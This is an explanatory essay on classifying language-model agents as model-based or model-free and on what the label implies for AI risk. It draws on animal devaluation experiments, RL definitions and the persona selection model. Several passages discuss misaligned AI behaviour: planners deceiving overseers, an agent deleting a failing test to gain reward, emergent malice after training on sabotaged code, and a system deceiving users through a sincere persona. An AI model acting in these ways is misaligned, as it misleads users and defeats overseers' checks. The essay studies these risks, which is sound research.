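# Classifying language-model agents as model-based or model-free, and what follows for their risk

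## What model-based and model-free mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from rewards. Researchers in the field classify agents by how they choose actions. A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. A model-free agent acts on values or tendencies that past reward has strengthened, without predicting outcomes when it acts. Researchers developed the distinction while working on programs that play games and control robots, and psychologists draw a very similar one for rats and people.

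Language-model agents don't fit neatly into either the model-based or the model-free category. These agents are programs built around a large language model that write software, search the web or operate a computer for a user. Developers train the language model first to predict human text and then with rewards, and some agents run inside software that simulates what an action would do. The label matters because many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume one kind of agent or the other.

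### The basic terms

An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts on it, and its environment is everything it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent passes its internal state to its policy, the policy returns an action, and the environment responds. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It can be a table with one row per situation or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

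A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, say 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation or action onward. A chess player who sacrifices the queen to force checkmate three moves later receives no reward at the moment of the sacrifice, but the move has a high value.

A value predicts only how much reward will come, though it is easy to confuse with a world model because both are predictions. A stored value of 10 does not specify whether the 10 will come as food or money, or what has to happen first. A world model is anything that predicts what will follow from an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several varieties, including models that predict the next observation, the next reward or the risk of a collision. It also gives a practical reason for wanting one: a drone cannot learn about obstacles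 by repeatedly crashing into them.

Planning at decision time means generating and comparing possible futures before choosing an action. Some definitions, including the one in the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), call an agent model-based even if its designers used a world model only to train it.

### Left pays 10, right pays 5

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Over many trips it has learned that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives a reward of 5, so it goes left. Someone then tells it that going left now gives a reward of 0.

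A planner updates its world model with the news, compares 0 with 5, and goes right on the next trip. It doesn't need to try the left path again first.

A value learner also holds the numbers 10 and 5, but as summaries of its own past trips. The news is not a reward, so nothing in its learning rule responds to it. It goes left again, receives 0, and only then adjusts. A common rule moves the stored value a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a fraction of 20%, the rule is

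new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value).

When the result is 0, each visit leaves 80% of the old value. The stored value of left goes from 10 to 8, then 6.4, 5.12 and 4.10, so the agent needs four visits before left falls below right. During those visits it misses 20 units of reward that it could have collected on the right. The switch takes seven visits if the fraction is 10% and two if it is 50%, but a large fraction also makes the value fluctuate when results are noisy.

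The value learner adapts even more slowly when more steps separate the choice from the reward. Suppose the left path leads to a room with a lever, and pressing the lever delivers the reward. When the agent enters the room, it moves its value for turning left 20% of the way towards its stored value for the lever. It then presses the lever and updates the lever's value too. The first disappointing trip doesn't change the value for turning left, because the lever's stored value was still 10 when the agent entered the room.

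| Trips since the lever stopped paying | Value stored for the lever | Value stored for turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 9.60 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 8.96 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 8.19 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 7.37 |
| 6 | 2.62 | 6.55 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 5.77 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 5.03 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 4.36 |

The agent now takes nine trips to change its choice at the fork. A planner still switches at once, because it can combine "left leads to the lever" with "the lever gives 0 reward". It goes wrong just as quickly if the new information is false or its model is inaccurate.

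Some model-free methods store no values and instead adjust the policy directly, making actions that earned reward more probable. An agent trained this way has the same trouble at the fork, because only new rewards can weaken its tendency to go left.

The planner and the value learner behave identically until the payoff changes. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI safety forum, discusses a similar example from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which one tic-tac-toe program searches through the game using its rules, another looks up every move in a giant table, and both play the same moves. Skill at a practised task is therefore poor evidence of how an agent chooses. Better evidence comes from a revaluation test, which changes a reward or a connection after learning and checks whether the agent's choices change before new practice.

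### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists developed tests of this kind for animals. They call an action goal-directed when it depends on what the animal knows about the outcome and how much it currently wants it. A habit is a response that a familiar stimulus triggers more or less automatically. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, credit the psychologist Anthony Dickinson with this distinction and illustrate it with driving. A beginner plans each manoeuvre, while a practised driver changes gear without thinking.

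In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then withdrew the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with a poison that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, but pressing it delivered nothing. The poisoned rats pressed less than the others from the start, although no press had ever made them ill. They seem to have combined two separate facts, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring nausea, much as the planner does at the fork. In 1982 Adams varied the amount of practice and found that, once the pellets had become repulsive, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing.

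In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), the neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan tied these results to reinforcement learning. They treated habit as the use of cached (stored) values and goal-directed action as tree search, which looks ahead through the sequences of outcomes that different actions could lead to. A cached value contains no information about which food produced it, so spoiling the food doesn't change the value.

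Tree search and caching have different strengths, which may explain why an animal would keep both. Tree search makes good use of scarce experience, since one new fact immediately changes the estimate for every action that leads to it. But each further step of looking ahead takes time and memory and adds error. Consulting a cache takes little of either, but the cache fills slowly. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each system is and acts on the more certain one. In their simulations, tree search controls behavior early in training, and the cache takes over a simple lever press after long practice. Tree search keeps control of the action nearest the food, and of tasks with two actions and two different rewards. Rats show roughly this pattern, though Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence about actions near the food is thinner. Their model is meant to reproduce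 the shape of the results, not the exact numbers.

Brain damage can impair one system and spare the other. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, still adjust their behavior when a reward is spoiled, however long they have trained. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to the change. A single animal evidently has both ways of choosing available, so whether a rat is model-based depends on the action and how much the rat has practiced it.

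*A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* cites studies in which heavily trained rats and humans continue a routine even after its outcome has lost its appeal. Drummond and Niv (2024) give the example of someone who has moved house but still turns towards the old address. They also warn against thinking of habits as blind. A person walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct corner, so an agent can respond sensibly to its surroundings without planning.

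A failed revaluation test also needs careful interpretation, because it points to habit only if the subject registered the change in the outcome's value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters who do too little to make an outcome unattractive can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, someone who still wants the chocolate has good reason to keep pressing the button.

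### How developers make a language-model agent

Rats learn a lever press from reward alone. A language-model agent has a longer history, and reward enters it late.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers start with a neural network whose weights are random and feed it an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The process involves no reward and no action. The result is an imitation-pretrained predictor, a language model whose predictions serve as its outputs. To generate text, software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless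 sociopath ASI* (2026), describes the step from predicting a token to producing one as a straightforward mechanical translation. This step turns the predictor into a policy before any reward has shaped it.

A predictor of this sort may well continue a question with more questions, because many web pages do. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request followed by a good answer. The model is still imitating, but from a small, chosen set of examples.

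Reinforcement learning from preferences adds reward to training. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict these choices by scoring answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Despite its name, this kind of reward model does not make the finished agent model-based, because it estimates how much a rater would like an answer, not what would happen if somebody acted on it. It is also normally not used after training.

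Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the rater's preferences with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, often writing out long reasoning before it answers, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. The reward applies to the whole attempt. In the simplest versions, training makes every token of a successful attempt more probable, including those in useless detours, because the check does not identify which steps led to the correct result.

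The last part is the scaffold, the software that calls the language model repeatedly, stores memory, runs tools and may search over actions. It need not change any weights. A simple scaffold executes the command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next command. A more elaborate one might request five candidate commands, have the model predict the result of each, and execute only the one with the best predicted result. The system as a whole then plans at decision time, regardless of what happens inside the network.

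### Why the label is thought to matter for risk

The worry about planners is that, given a goal and a good enough world model, they may pick any action whose predicted outcome scores well. That could include deceiving the people who oversee them, even if no such action ever occurred in training. A model-free agent repeats what was rewarded, so on this view its misbehaviour should resemble something that once earned reward, and in strange surroundings it should fall back on familiar routines or flounder. *My AGI Threat Model*, a forum post whose subtitle names a misaligned model-based agent as the danger, assumes a system that makes foresighted, strategic plans. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes similarly expects systems that search for actions to fulfil desires about the future to be ruthless by default, but not systems that imitate people, since most people are not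 ruthless.

This claim still needs examining, and it fits the two labels only loosely. Byrnes classes reinforcement-learning agents in general as dangerous, along with planners, and mainly contrasts them with imitation. A reply to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* objects that strong model-free game players, such as AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, also seem fairly goal-directed. Planning may even improve safety. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an agent that looks ahead can discover an unacceptable outcome in its plan and avoid it, whereas an agent without a model would have to cause the outcome to discover it. This advantage holds only if the agent accurately estimates the reward for actions it has never taken.

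## Choosing a definition and deciding what to classify

Researchers have classified AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as both model-based and model-free. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* calls it model-based because it uses the rules of the game to search through future positions. A reply to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* lists AlphaZero with its search switched off among strong model-free agents. The labels don't conflict, because the survey classifies the whole program and the reply classifies only its neural network. Language-model agents have more parts than AlphaZero, so it is easier to be confused about what a label covers.

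### Four things to classify

The label "model-based" or "model-free" can describe the training algorithm, the trained network, the network while it writes out its reasoning, or the whole system with its scaffold.

Developers might train a coding agent by rewarding it for passing tests. The training algorithm only scores finished attempts and never predicts what a change to the code would do. The network it produces writes several pages before acting on a hard bug, so it can list three possible fixes, predict what each would break, and pick one. The scaffold might then apply each fix to a copy of the program and keep the one that passes the most tests.

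Whether this agent is model-based depends on which part of it is being classified. The training algorithm is not model-based. The written reasoning may be, if the agent's choice really depends on the predictions in it. The whole system compares outcomes before it commits to a fix, whatever happens inside the network. A single run of the network, which produces one token, is the hardest to classify because any comparison it makes is invisible from outside.

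### Five definitions

In machine learning, "model-based" and "model-free" usually describe the learning algorithm. By this training definition, an agent is model-based if it was trained with the help of a transition model, which is a world model that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, follow the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in describing two uses of such a model. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current situation to select an action. In background planning, the agent practises on imagined experience to update its stored values, which it looks up when it has to act. Both count as model-based reinforcement learning. *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of McGill University course slides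 that draws on the same textbook, uses "planning" to mean improving a policy with a model, even if the agent does no planning when it acts.

Suppose Dyna, a background-planning method from 1990, is choosing at the fork with the lever, and someone corrects its model so that the lever now gives a reward of 0. Dyna simulates trips to the lever and updates its values after each one. Nine simulated trips change its values as much as nine real trips change the value learner's, so Dyna goes right on its next real trip. If its developers had turned off the simulated trips before the correction, Dyna would have kept going left like any other value learner.

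Good performance doesn't show how an agent uses its model. Alver and Precup prove that simple versions of decision-time planning and of learning values from imagined experience end up performing equally well once the best plan in the model is also the best plan in reality. With neural networks, they expect decision-time planning to do as well or better, because errors in a half-trained model can do lasting damage to values learned from imagined experience.

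*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also requires the agent to store a learned solution covering all situations. A program that only plans, using a learned model and discarding each plan afterward, does not meet this requirement.

Under the decision-time definition, an agent is model-based if it plans when choosing an action, regardless of how it learned. Most arguments about scheming or foresighted agents assume this definition.

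The revaluation definition comes from the animal experiments and concerns behaviour alone. Under it, an agent is model-based if it passes revaluation tests. *Steering subsystems*, a post by the cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd, cites a similar criterion from DeepMind researchers, who define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Some writers define the terms by what the agent contains. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) describes model-free agents as ones that neither learn nor have a model of the world. The matching world-model definition counts an agent as model-based if its network contains predictions of what follows from actions, in a form that the network or the software around it can use. A network that represents only the present situation, such as the position of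 every piece on a board, doesn't qualify.

The last definition separates search from recall. In a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimization, in which a system works out the best response afresh for each situation, from amortized optimization, in which it learns a function from problems to solutions in advance and then applies that function quickly to each new problem. "Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Suppose a search takes 100 seconds per chess position, while a network takes 1,000,000 seconds to train and 0.01 seconds per position afterwards. The network takes less total time after about 10,000 positions. By the search definition, an agent is model-based if it optimizes now instead of recalling the result of past optimization.

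Millidge treats the distinction between direct and amortized optimization as closely related to the usual one between model-based and model-free, and he finds it confusing that people call direct optimization "model-based RL". With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, whereas an amortized one would find the best summary of its training data, which may not contain a good solution. Most strong systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, used learned estimates to decide where to search. A later post, Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", therefore treats them as ends of a spectrum.

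### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the five definitions to four agents. The base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, and it answers immediately. The reasoning model has also had outcome-based reinforcement learning, and it writes out its reasoning before answering. The third agent is a whole system, including a scaffold that compares the predicted results of several actions. The fourth is a small network that developers trained from scratch in a simulated environment and then froze.

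| Definition | Base model | Reasoning model | Language model in a search scaffold | Small network from a simulated environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a transition model helped to train it | No | Usually no | Usually no | Yes, if the simulator counts as a model |
| Decision-time: it compares possible futures before acting | Not by design | Sometimes | Yes | Not by design |
| Revaluation: it adjusts before new practice | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the news reaches its predictions | No, unless it can observe the news |
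| World model: its network holds usable predictions | Yes, in part | Yes, in part | Yes, in part | Not necessarily |
| Search: it optimizes afresh | Not by design | Sometimes | Yes | Not by design |

The base model most clearly counts as model-based under the world-model definition. Given a story in which someone deletes the only copy of a company's database, it will continue with plausible consequences. Millidge describes prompt writing as working out how best to query a world model. But a network that can predict the consequences of deleting a database doesn't necessarily use that prediction when it writes a delete command. Pretraining doesn't require the network to compare alternatives, but it may have produced some form of internal search anyway, so the decision-time and search rows say "not by design" rather than "no".

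The base model can also pass a revaluation test without planning. Unlike the value learner at the fork, it receives the news of a changed payoff as part of its input, and "so she went right" is a likely continuation. A fixed policy can respond correctly to such news if similar news appeared in training. *Steering subsystems* makes the same point about habits. Someone who has often opened the fridge when full and found it unrewarding will stop opening it when full, without any planning.

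For the reasoning model, the training row is marked "usually no" because the algorithm only scores finished attempts. It restarts the problem, but it doesn't use a model to look ahead from the middle of an attempt. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* defines a model as reversible access to the environment, meaning that the agent can return to the same situation and try something else. Taken literally, this definition is too broad to be useful. It would make much ordinary language-model training model-based, since a developer who samples sixteen answers to the same mathematics question has that kind of access.

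Written reasoning can satisfy the decision-time definition when the model describes what several actions would lead to and chooses on that basis. Millidge regards chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason in writing, as eliciting a very basic form of direct optimization. But reasoning can count as direct optimization without meeting the decision-time definition. Suppose the model has to factor x² − 5x + 6. It needs two numbers whose product is 6 and whose sum is 5, so it tries 1 and 6, rejects them, and then finds 2 and 3. The model searches for the answer on the spot but doesn't predict what an action would do to the world. At other times it may recall the factors from training and write down a derivation afterwards, which satisfies neither definition. Both rows are marked "sometimes" because the answer depends on the task.

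The search scaffold passes every test except the training one. Its developers typically train the language model first and add the search later, so no transition model has helped set the weights. If they then train the language model to imitate the actions that the search selected, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, the scaffold passes that test too. It passes the revaluation test only if it doesn't rely on stale information. If it saved its predictions last week and reuses them today, it will go left at the fork however good its search is.

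The small network trained in a simulated environment reverses this pattern. Researchers have trained policies entirely on experience generated by a learned model, using real data only to train the model, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* counts such methods as model-based. The condition in the table depends on whether the simulator is part of the algorithm or part of the environment. A simulator serves as a transition model if it stands in for a real system that the agent will later act on. If the developer regards the simulator as the environment itself, an ordinary model-free algorithm can learn in it and still count as model-free, as with agents that learn video games.

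In either case the finished network may be only a set of trained responses that specify what to do in each situation, with no record of how the simulator works. If its weights are fixed and its inputs don't show that a reward has changed, it cannot pass a revaluation test. The classification in the world-model row is different if the developer starts from a language model instead of a fresh network, because pretraining has already supplied some of the predictions.

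### Goals, intentions and reinforcement

In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi suggested that the agents that safety researchers call goal-directed might be model-based agents. His post introduces model-based agents as those that learn from both real and simulated experience, which is the training definition. But its main example, a tic-tac-toe program that searches through the game, fits the decision-time definition. The post also quotes psychologists' idea of behaviour controlled by knowledge of its consequences, which is the idea behind revaluation tests.

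These three definitions don't cover the same agents. The searching program may never have learned anything, and the program with the giant table could have filled it by practising in a simulator. The "habitual" program could therefore be the model-based one under the training definition. Shimi left open whether the two ideas are the same.

One reply to the post gave a counterexample to part of the equation. A robot that keeps its right hand on the wall will get out of any simply connected maze. It seems at least somewhat goal-directed, yet it's hard to find a model in it. Another reply objected that whether it helps to describe something as an agent doesn't depend on which abstractions its programmers used. These objections weaken the inference from "has goals" to "has a model" much more than the inference from "searches for ways to reach a goal" to "has goals".

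Herd describes three ways a system can steer towards something, rather than classifying systems as model-based or model-free. In habitual steering, a critic (a network that estimates value) helps to train the policy but is not used to choose actions. In predictive steering, the system predicts where each action would lead and uses the critic's estimates to choose. In explicit-goal steering, the system adopts a stated goal, such as starting a business, and breaks it down into subgoals. Herd places language-model agents in this last group because their software typically begins by prompting the model for a plan to achieve a given goal.

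Agents do not necessarily reach these levels in order. A language-model agent can write a ten-step plan towards a goal without predicting how an alternative plan would turn out, so it can have explicit goals and still not meet the decision-time definition. Herd calls the borders he draws fuzzy and allows that a network trained only by simple reinforcement might learn to emulate a steering system. He also considers "model-based" a vague term for anything much more complex than simple reinforcement learning, though he still applies it to human decisions in which people envision outcomes before acting.

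Safety researchers also disagree about what "reinforcement learning" means, which affects the common advice that developers should use less of it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* defines the term to include model-based methods but exclude pure planning, which stores no general solution. Some safety researchers would exclude model-based methods too, arguing that a definition broad enough to include them covers almost any way of doing a task well and so predicts little about how a system will behave. Others regard model-based methods as a central case. They define reinforcement learning as what developers need when some outputs are better than others but nobody can supply the right one, so the system has to explore. This definition excludes pretraining because the text supplies the correct next token.

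Suppose a developer halves the amount of reward training and adds a scaffold that searches for actions to reach a stated goal. The agent now involves less reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, so the advice that "less reinforcement learning is safer" would favor this change even though it turns the agent into a planner. In the broad sense, the advice does cover planners that learn by exploring, but it also covers training in which the reward determines almost every movement, which leaves the agent little more room to improvise than imitation would. Anyone giving this advice needs to specify which systems they are comparing and how much freedom each has to find its own solution.

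Ashton and Franklin ask whether a model-free agent can intend anything. They start from an account in legal philosophy that doesn't mention planning, on which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent rewarded for an outcome in training could be said to want it, and since training made the actions that produced the outcome more likely, its policy in some sense embodies the belief. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch "belief" too far, because the agent can't tell whether the outcome can be reached from its current state. They offer a second test, on which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without it. An agent with stored values could register such a failure as disappointment.

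Ashton and Franklin's argument depends on whether they classify the finished policy alone or together with its training. They attribute desires to the agent because it has a reward function, but the reward function belongs to training, and a finished policy may run for years without receiving a reward. An agent that stores no values also can't register disappointment. They partly accept this, concluding that a model-free agent can be called intentional only in conjunction with the environment that trained it. That is a reasonable basis for assigning responsibility. If a recommender system learned to maximize engagement by changing its users' tastes, its training history explains why it does so, but that doesn't mean it can invent a new way of changing them.

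### Matching the definition to the question

An investigator who wants to know whether an agent has learned habits from a simulator's mistakes needs the training definition. The decision-time definition suits someone worried that an agent will choose a harmful action that nobody rewarded because the agent predicts it will work. An operator who plans to change a rule or penalty can use a revaluation test to check directly whether the agent will adjust before it makes serious mistakes. The world-model definition is the most informative for someone deciding whether to release a network's weights, since outsiders can build a planner around any network that predicts consequences well.

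The search definition is relevant to how an agent behaves when it gets more computation. Millidge argues that a direct optimizer can, with enough computation, depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, while an amortized one should mostly stay near what its training data support. A commenter on his post replied that researchers can describe any system as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make a system benign. Millidge accepts the related risk that training by amortized optimization could produce a network that searches internally. Applying the search definition therefore requires examining what the network does, because its training method isn't enough to classify it.

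An argument goes wrong when it labels an agent under one definition and draws consequences from another. For example, someone might argue that an agent is model-based because developers trained it in a simulated environment, that model-based agents choose actions by their predicted outcomes, and that this agent may therefore deceive its overseers if it predicts that deceiving them will benefit it. The first step uses the training definition and the second uses the decision-time definition. A frozen network of trained responses can meet the training definition, but that is no evidence that it predicts outcomes when choosing actions.

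An agent trained with a model-free algorithm can still use its written reasoning or its scaffold to compare outcomes that never occurred in training. The reassuring argument overlooks this and so has the same flaw. It infers that the agent is model-free because its training algorithm is, and then that the agent will only repeat what earned reward. "With this scaffold, the agent predicts the result of each command before running it" is a safer premise than "the agent is model-based", because it specifies what is being classified and by what test, and someone can check it.

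## How far the agent's competence comes from predicting human text

A machine can be programmed with a skill, learn it by trial and error, or copy it from someone who already has it. Pretraining works mostly by copying, without rewards or any need to compare outcomes, so a base model doesn't fit well as either model-based or model-free. Some safety researchers therefore treat predictors pretrained by imitation as a third category, alongside planners and agents that repeat what earned reward. Whether a finished agent belongs in this third category depends partly on how much of its competence still comes from pretraining after developers have trained it further with rewards.

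### From observation to behaviour

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when the language models of 2025 produce an output that forms part of a skilful plan, they do so because people would write something like it in similar circumstances. He contrasts them with brain-like AGI, his name for a future agent that learns by reward and plans with a learned world model, as he thinks brains do. Such an agent would produce the output because it serves a plan, and it would choose the plan because of past and present rewards.

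The argument rests on the fact that a language model mechanically outputs the tokens it predicts. This turns observations of human text directly into behaviour, without any wish to imitate. Byrnes thinks nothing like this happens in people, whose predictions of what they will see and hear are separate from the commands they send to their muscles. People imitate each other only when they want to. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model doesn't choose whom to imitate in this way, and it uses the same procedure to continue a saint's letter and a scammer's email.

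Brains may still learn by prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly guesses its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to guess better, building a world model in the process. If the theory is right, brains and language models have similar training objectives. According to Byrnes, they differ in that only the language model's predictions also serve as actions.

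Byrnes also cautions that a network has to generalise to situations no document covers, and may do so in ways no person would, as when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot issued death threats. He adds that the training text is a poor record of how people behave, since much of it is fiction or raw data.

### Counting the contribution in bits

Byrnes attributes 99% of the agent's competence to imitation, and supports this with an example that he calls somewhat made up. He imagines prompting a model for a difficult mathematical proof, and guesses how likely the model is to get it right after each stage of training. The stages can be compared in bits, where each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, so a tenfold increase is about 3.3 bits.

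| Stage | Probability of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Preference training | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

His own figures therefore give 95%, not 99%. The gap matters less than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the first number, the chance of one in 10⁵⁰. That is roughly the chance of drawing a particular string of eleven tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and real proofs are longer. For a particular string of 500 tokens, the same calculation puts pretraining's share of the bits above 99.8%, though allowing for the many possible wordings of a correct proof would lower that figure somewhat.

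Most of those bits account for spelling, grammar and staying on the subject. Suppose the comparison starts instead from a network that writes fluent mathematical prose without understanding it, and that one in a million of its attempts happens to be correct. Pretraining then raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is 10 bits, and the two later stages add 8.2. The later stages' share rises from 5% to 45%, although the finished model is the same. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should state the starting point.

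The count does reflect a real constraint from the order of training, since reward can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. If the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a developer who samples a thousand attempts can expect about one success to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, the developer would never see one. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others and seldom builds new ones. He also argues that preference training uses far less computation than pretraining, and that developers set it up to keep the weights from drifting far. Outcome-based training uses more computation, but as he understands it, most of that goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing weights.

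Bits are a poor guide to usefulness, though. The 8.2 bits from later training raise the chance of success on each such proof from 0.1% to 30%, which makes the agent practical to use. An agent that needs three such proofs in a row will then succeed about once in 37 tries, instead of about once in a billion.

Bit counts are an even worse guide to conduct than to competence. Suppose a pretrained model, faced with a failing test, deletes the test one time in sixteen and otherwise tries to fix the program. If training with a badly designed reward makes the deletion nearly certain, the change takes only four bits. A model could get 99% of its competence from human text and still have learned from reward what to use it for.

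Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb could fail if outcome-based training grows enough, and says that worries about deception should grow with it. His figures are guesses from June 2025, and developers have since trained more heavily on outcomes. Experiments on how much such training adds have so far produced conflicting results.

### One network, many characters

Human text comes from millions of writers who disagree with each other, so it isn't obvious whom a predictor imitates. On the simulator view, which safety researchers developed for base models, it imitates whoever the text so far suggests. The network has learned general rules for how texts continue, the prompt supplies a starting situation, and generating tokens runs that situation forward. The usual comparison is to the laws of physics, which govern both a person walking uphill and a stone rolling down but don't share the person's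 goal of reaching the top.

The characters in a generated text can therefore have goals that the network does not share. It can write both sides of a negotiation, and it will let a villain's scheme collapse if stories of that sort usually end that way. Its ability sets an upper limit on theirs but no lower one. Given the opening moves of a game between two beginners, an accurate predictor should continue with beginners' mistakes. (The view doesn't require the network to contain a detailed replica of the world that produced the text. What it simulates is the text's next state.)

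*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the simulator view to cover assistants, which need to be the same character every time. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they say the idea isn't original to them. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate a wide range of personas, meaning characters with beliefs, aims and habits. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

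The account explains some results that are otherwise hard to explain. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm people, although no training example mentioned harming anyone. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. The same flawed code has no such effect if the prompts openly ask for insecure code, because a helpful person would then write it too. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

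Researchers have also found evidence inside networks that later training reuses features learned from human text. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious through narrow training, the feature that most strongly controlled the malicious behavior was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may just be easier to find than new ones. Some of Claude's human manner has a simpler cause, since Anthropic trains Claude to be warm in conversation, as its short public summary *The persona selection model* acknowledges.

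A coin-flip experiment is evidence against the purest form of the view, that a trained assistant is still only a predictor. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the flip's result and let the model finish it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, including ones with the sides swapped, the model favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

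The model favoured heads, whereas simply predicting a coin flip would give heads and tails equal probability. It was also completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Later training may have given the network preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything else the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

The answer affects where someone classifying an agent should look for its goals. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a system could deceive its users without any of its characters intending to. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system still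 deceives its users, but Bob is sincere, so an investigator who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

*The Persona Selection Model* suggests that most goal-directed behaviour will continue to come from the characters, because adapting an existing character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. This is a tendency, and learning from scratch is possible: some game-playing networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human examples. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training would make goals that don't come from a character more likely. They haven't noticed the persona account becoming less predictive during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

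### Doubts about relying on a persona

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post written in response, grants that the account is roughly true but argues that it fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. No training text contains a real superintelligence, so the network would have to extrapolate how its helpful character would behave as one. People's values would also change if they became far more intelligent, but the post argues that they would change through a different process, since nobody would choose to grow up by doing endless programming and mathematics problems for reward.

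Replies to the post weaken this somewhat. One is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no kind, superintelligent examples to follow. Another is that the model probably won't suddenly notice that it has become superintelligent and rethink how to behave, so the traits that training has favoured should mostly carry over. Neither side has experimental evidence.

The post makes a second argument that applies to present agents. It describes the simplest useful form of written reasoning as a loop in which the model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes a different one, repeats this a few times and picks the best. The loop needs machinery for avoiding repetition and checking each answer against the question, and none of it belongs to any particular character. A persona can influence only which answers come up and how the model judges them. For example, if a baby sits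 between a robot and the coffee machine, a friendly character won't propose kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea after considering the result.

Reward can then improve the loop until it resembles the tree search of a game-playing program. The resulting agent might plan in a way that draws little on any character in the text, but still judge its plans by a character's standards. Calling that agent "a persona" would accurately describe its standards but not how it plans.

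### Predicting people can be harder than being one

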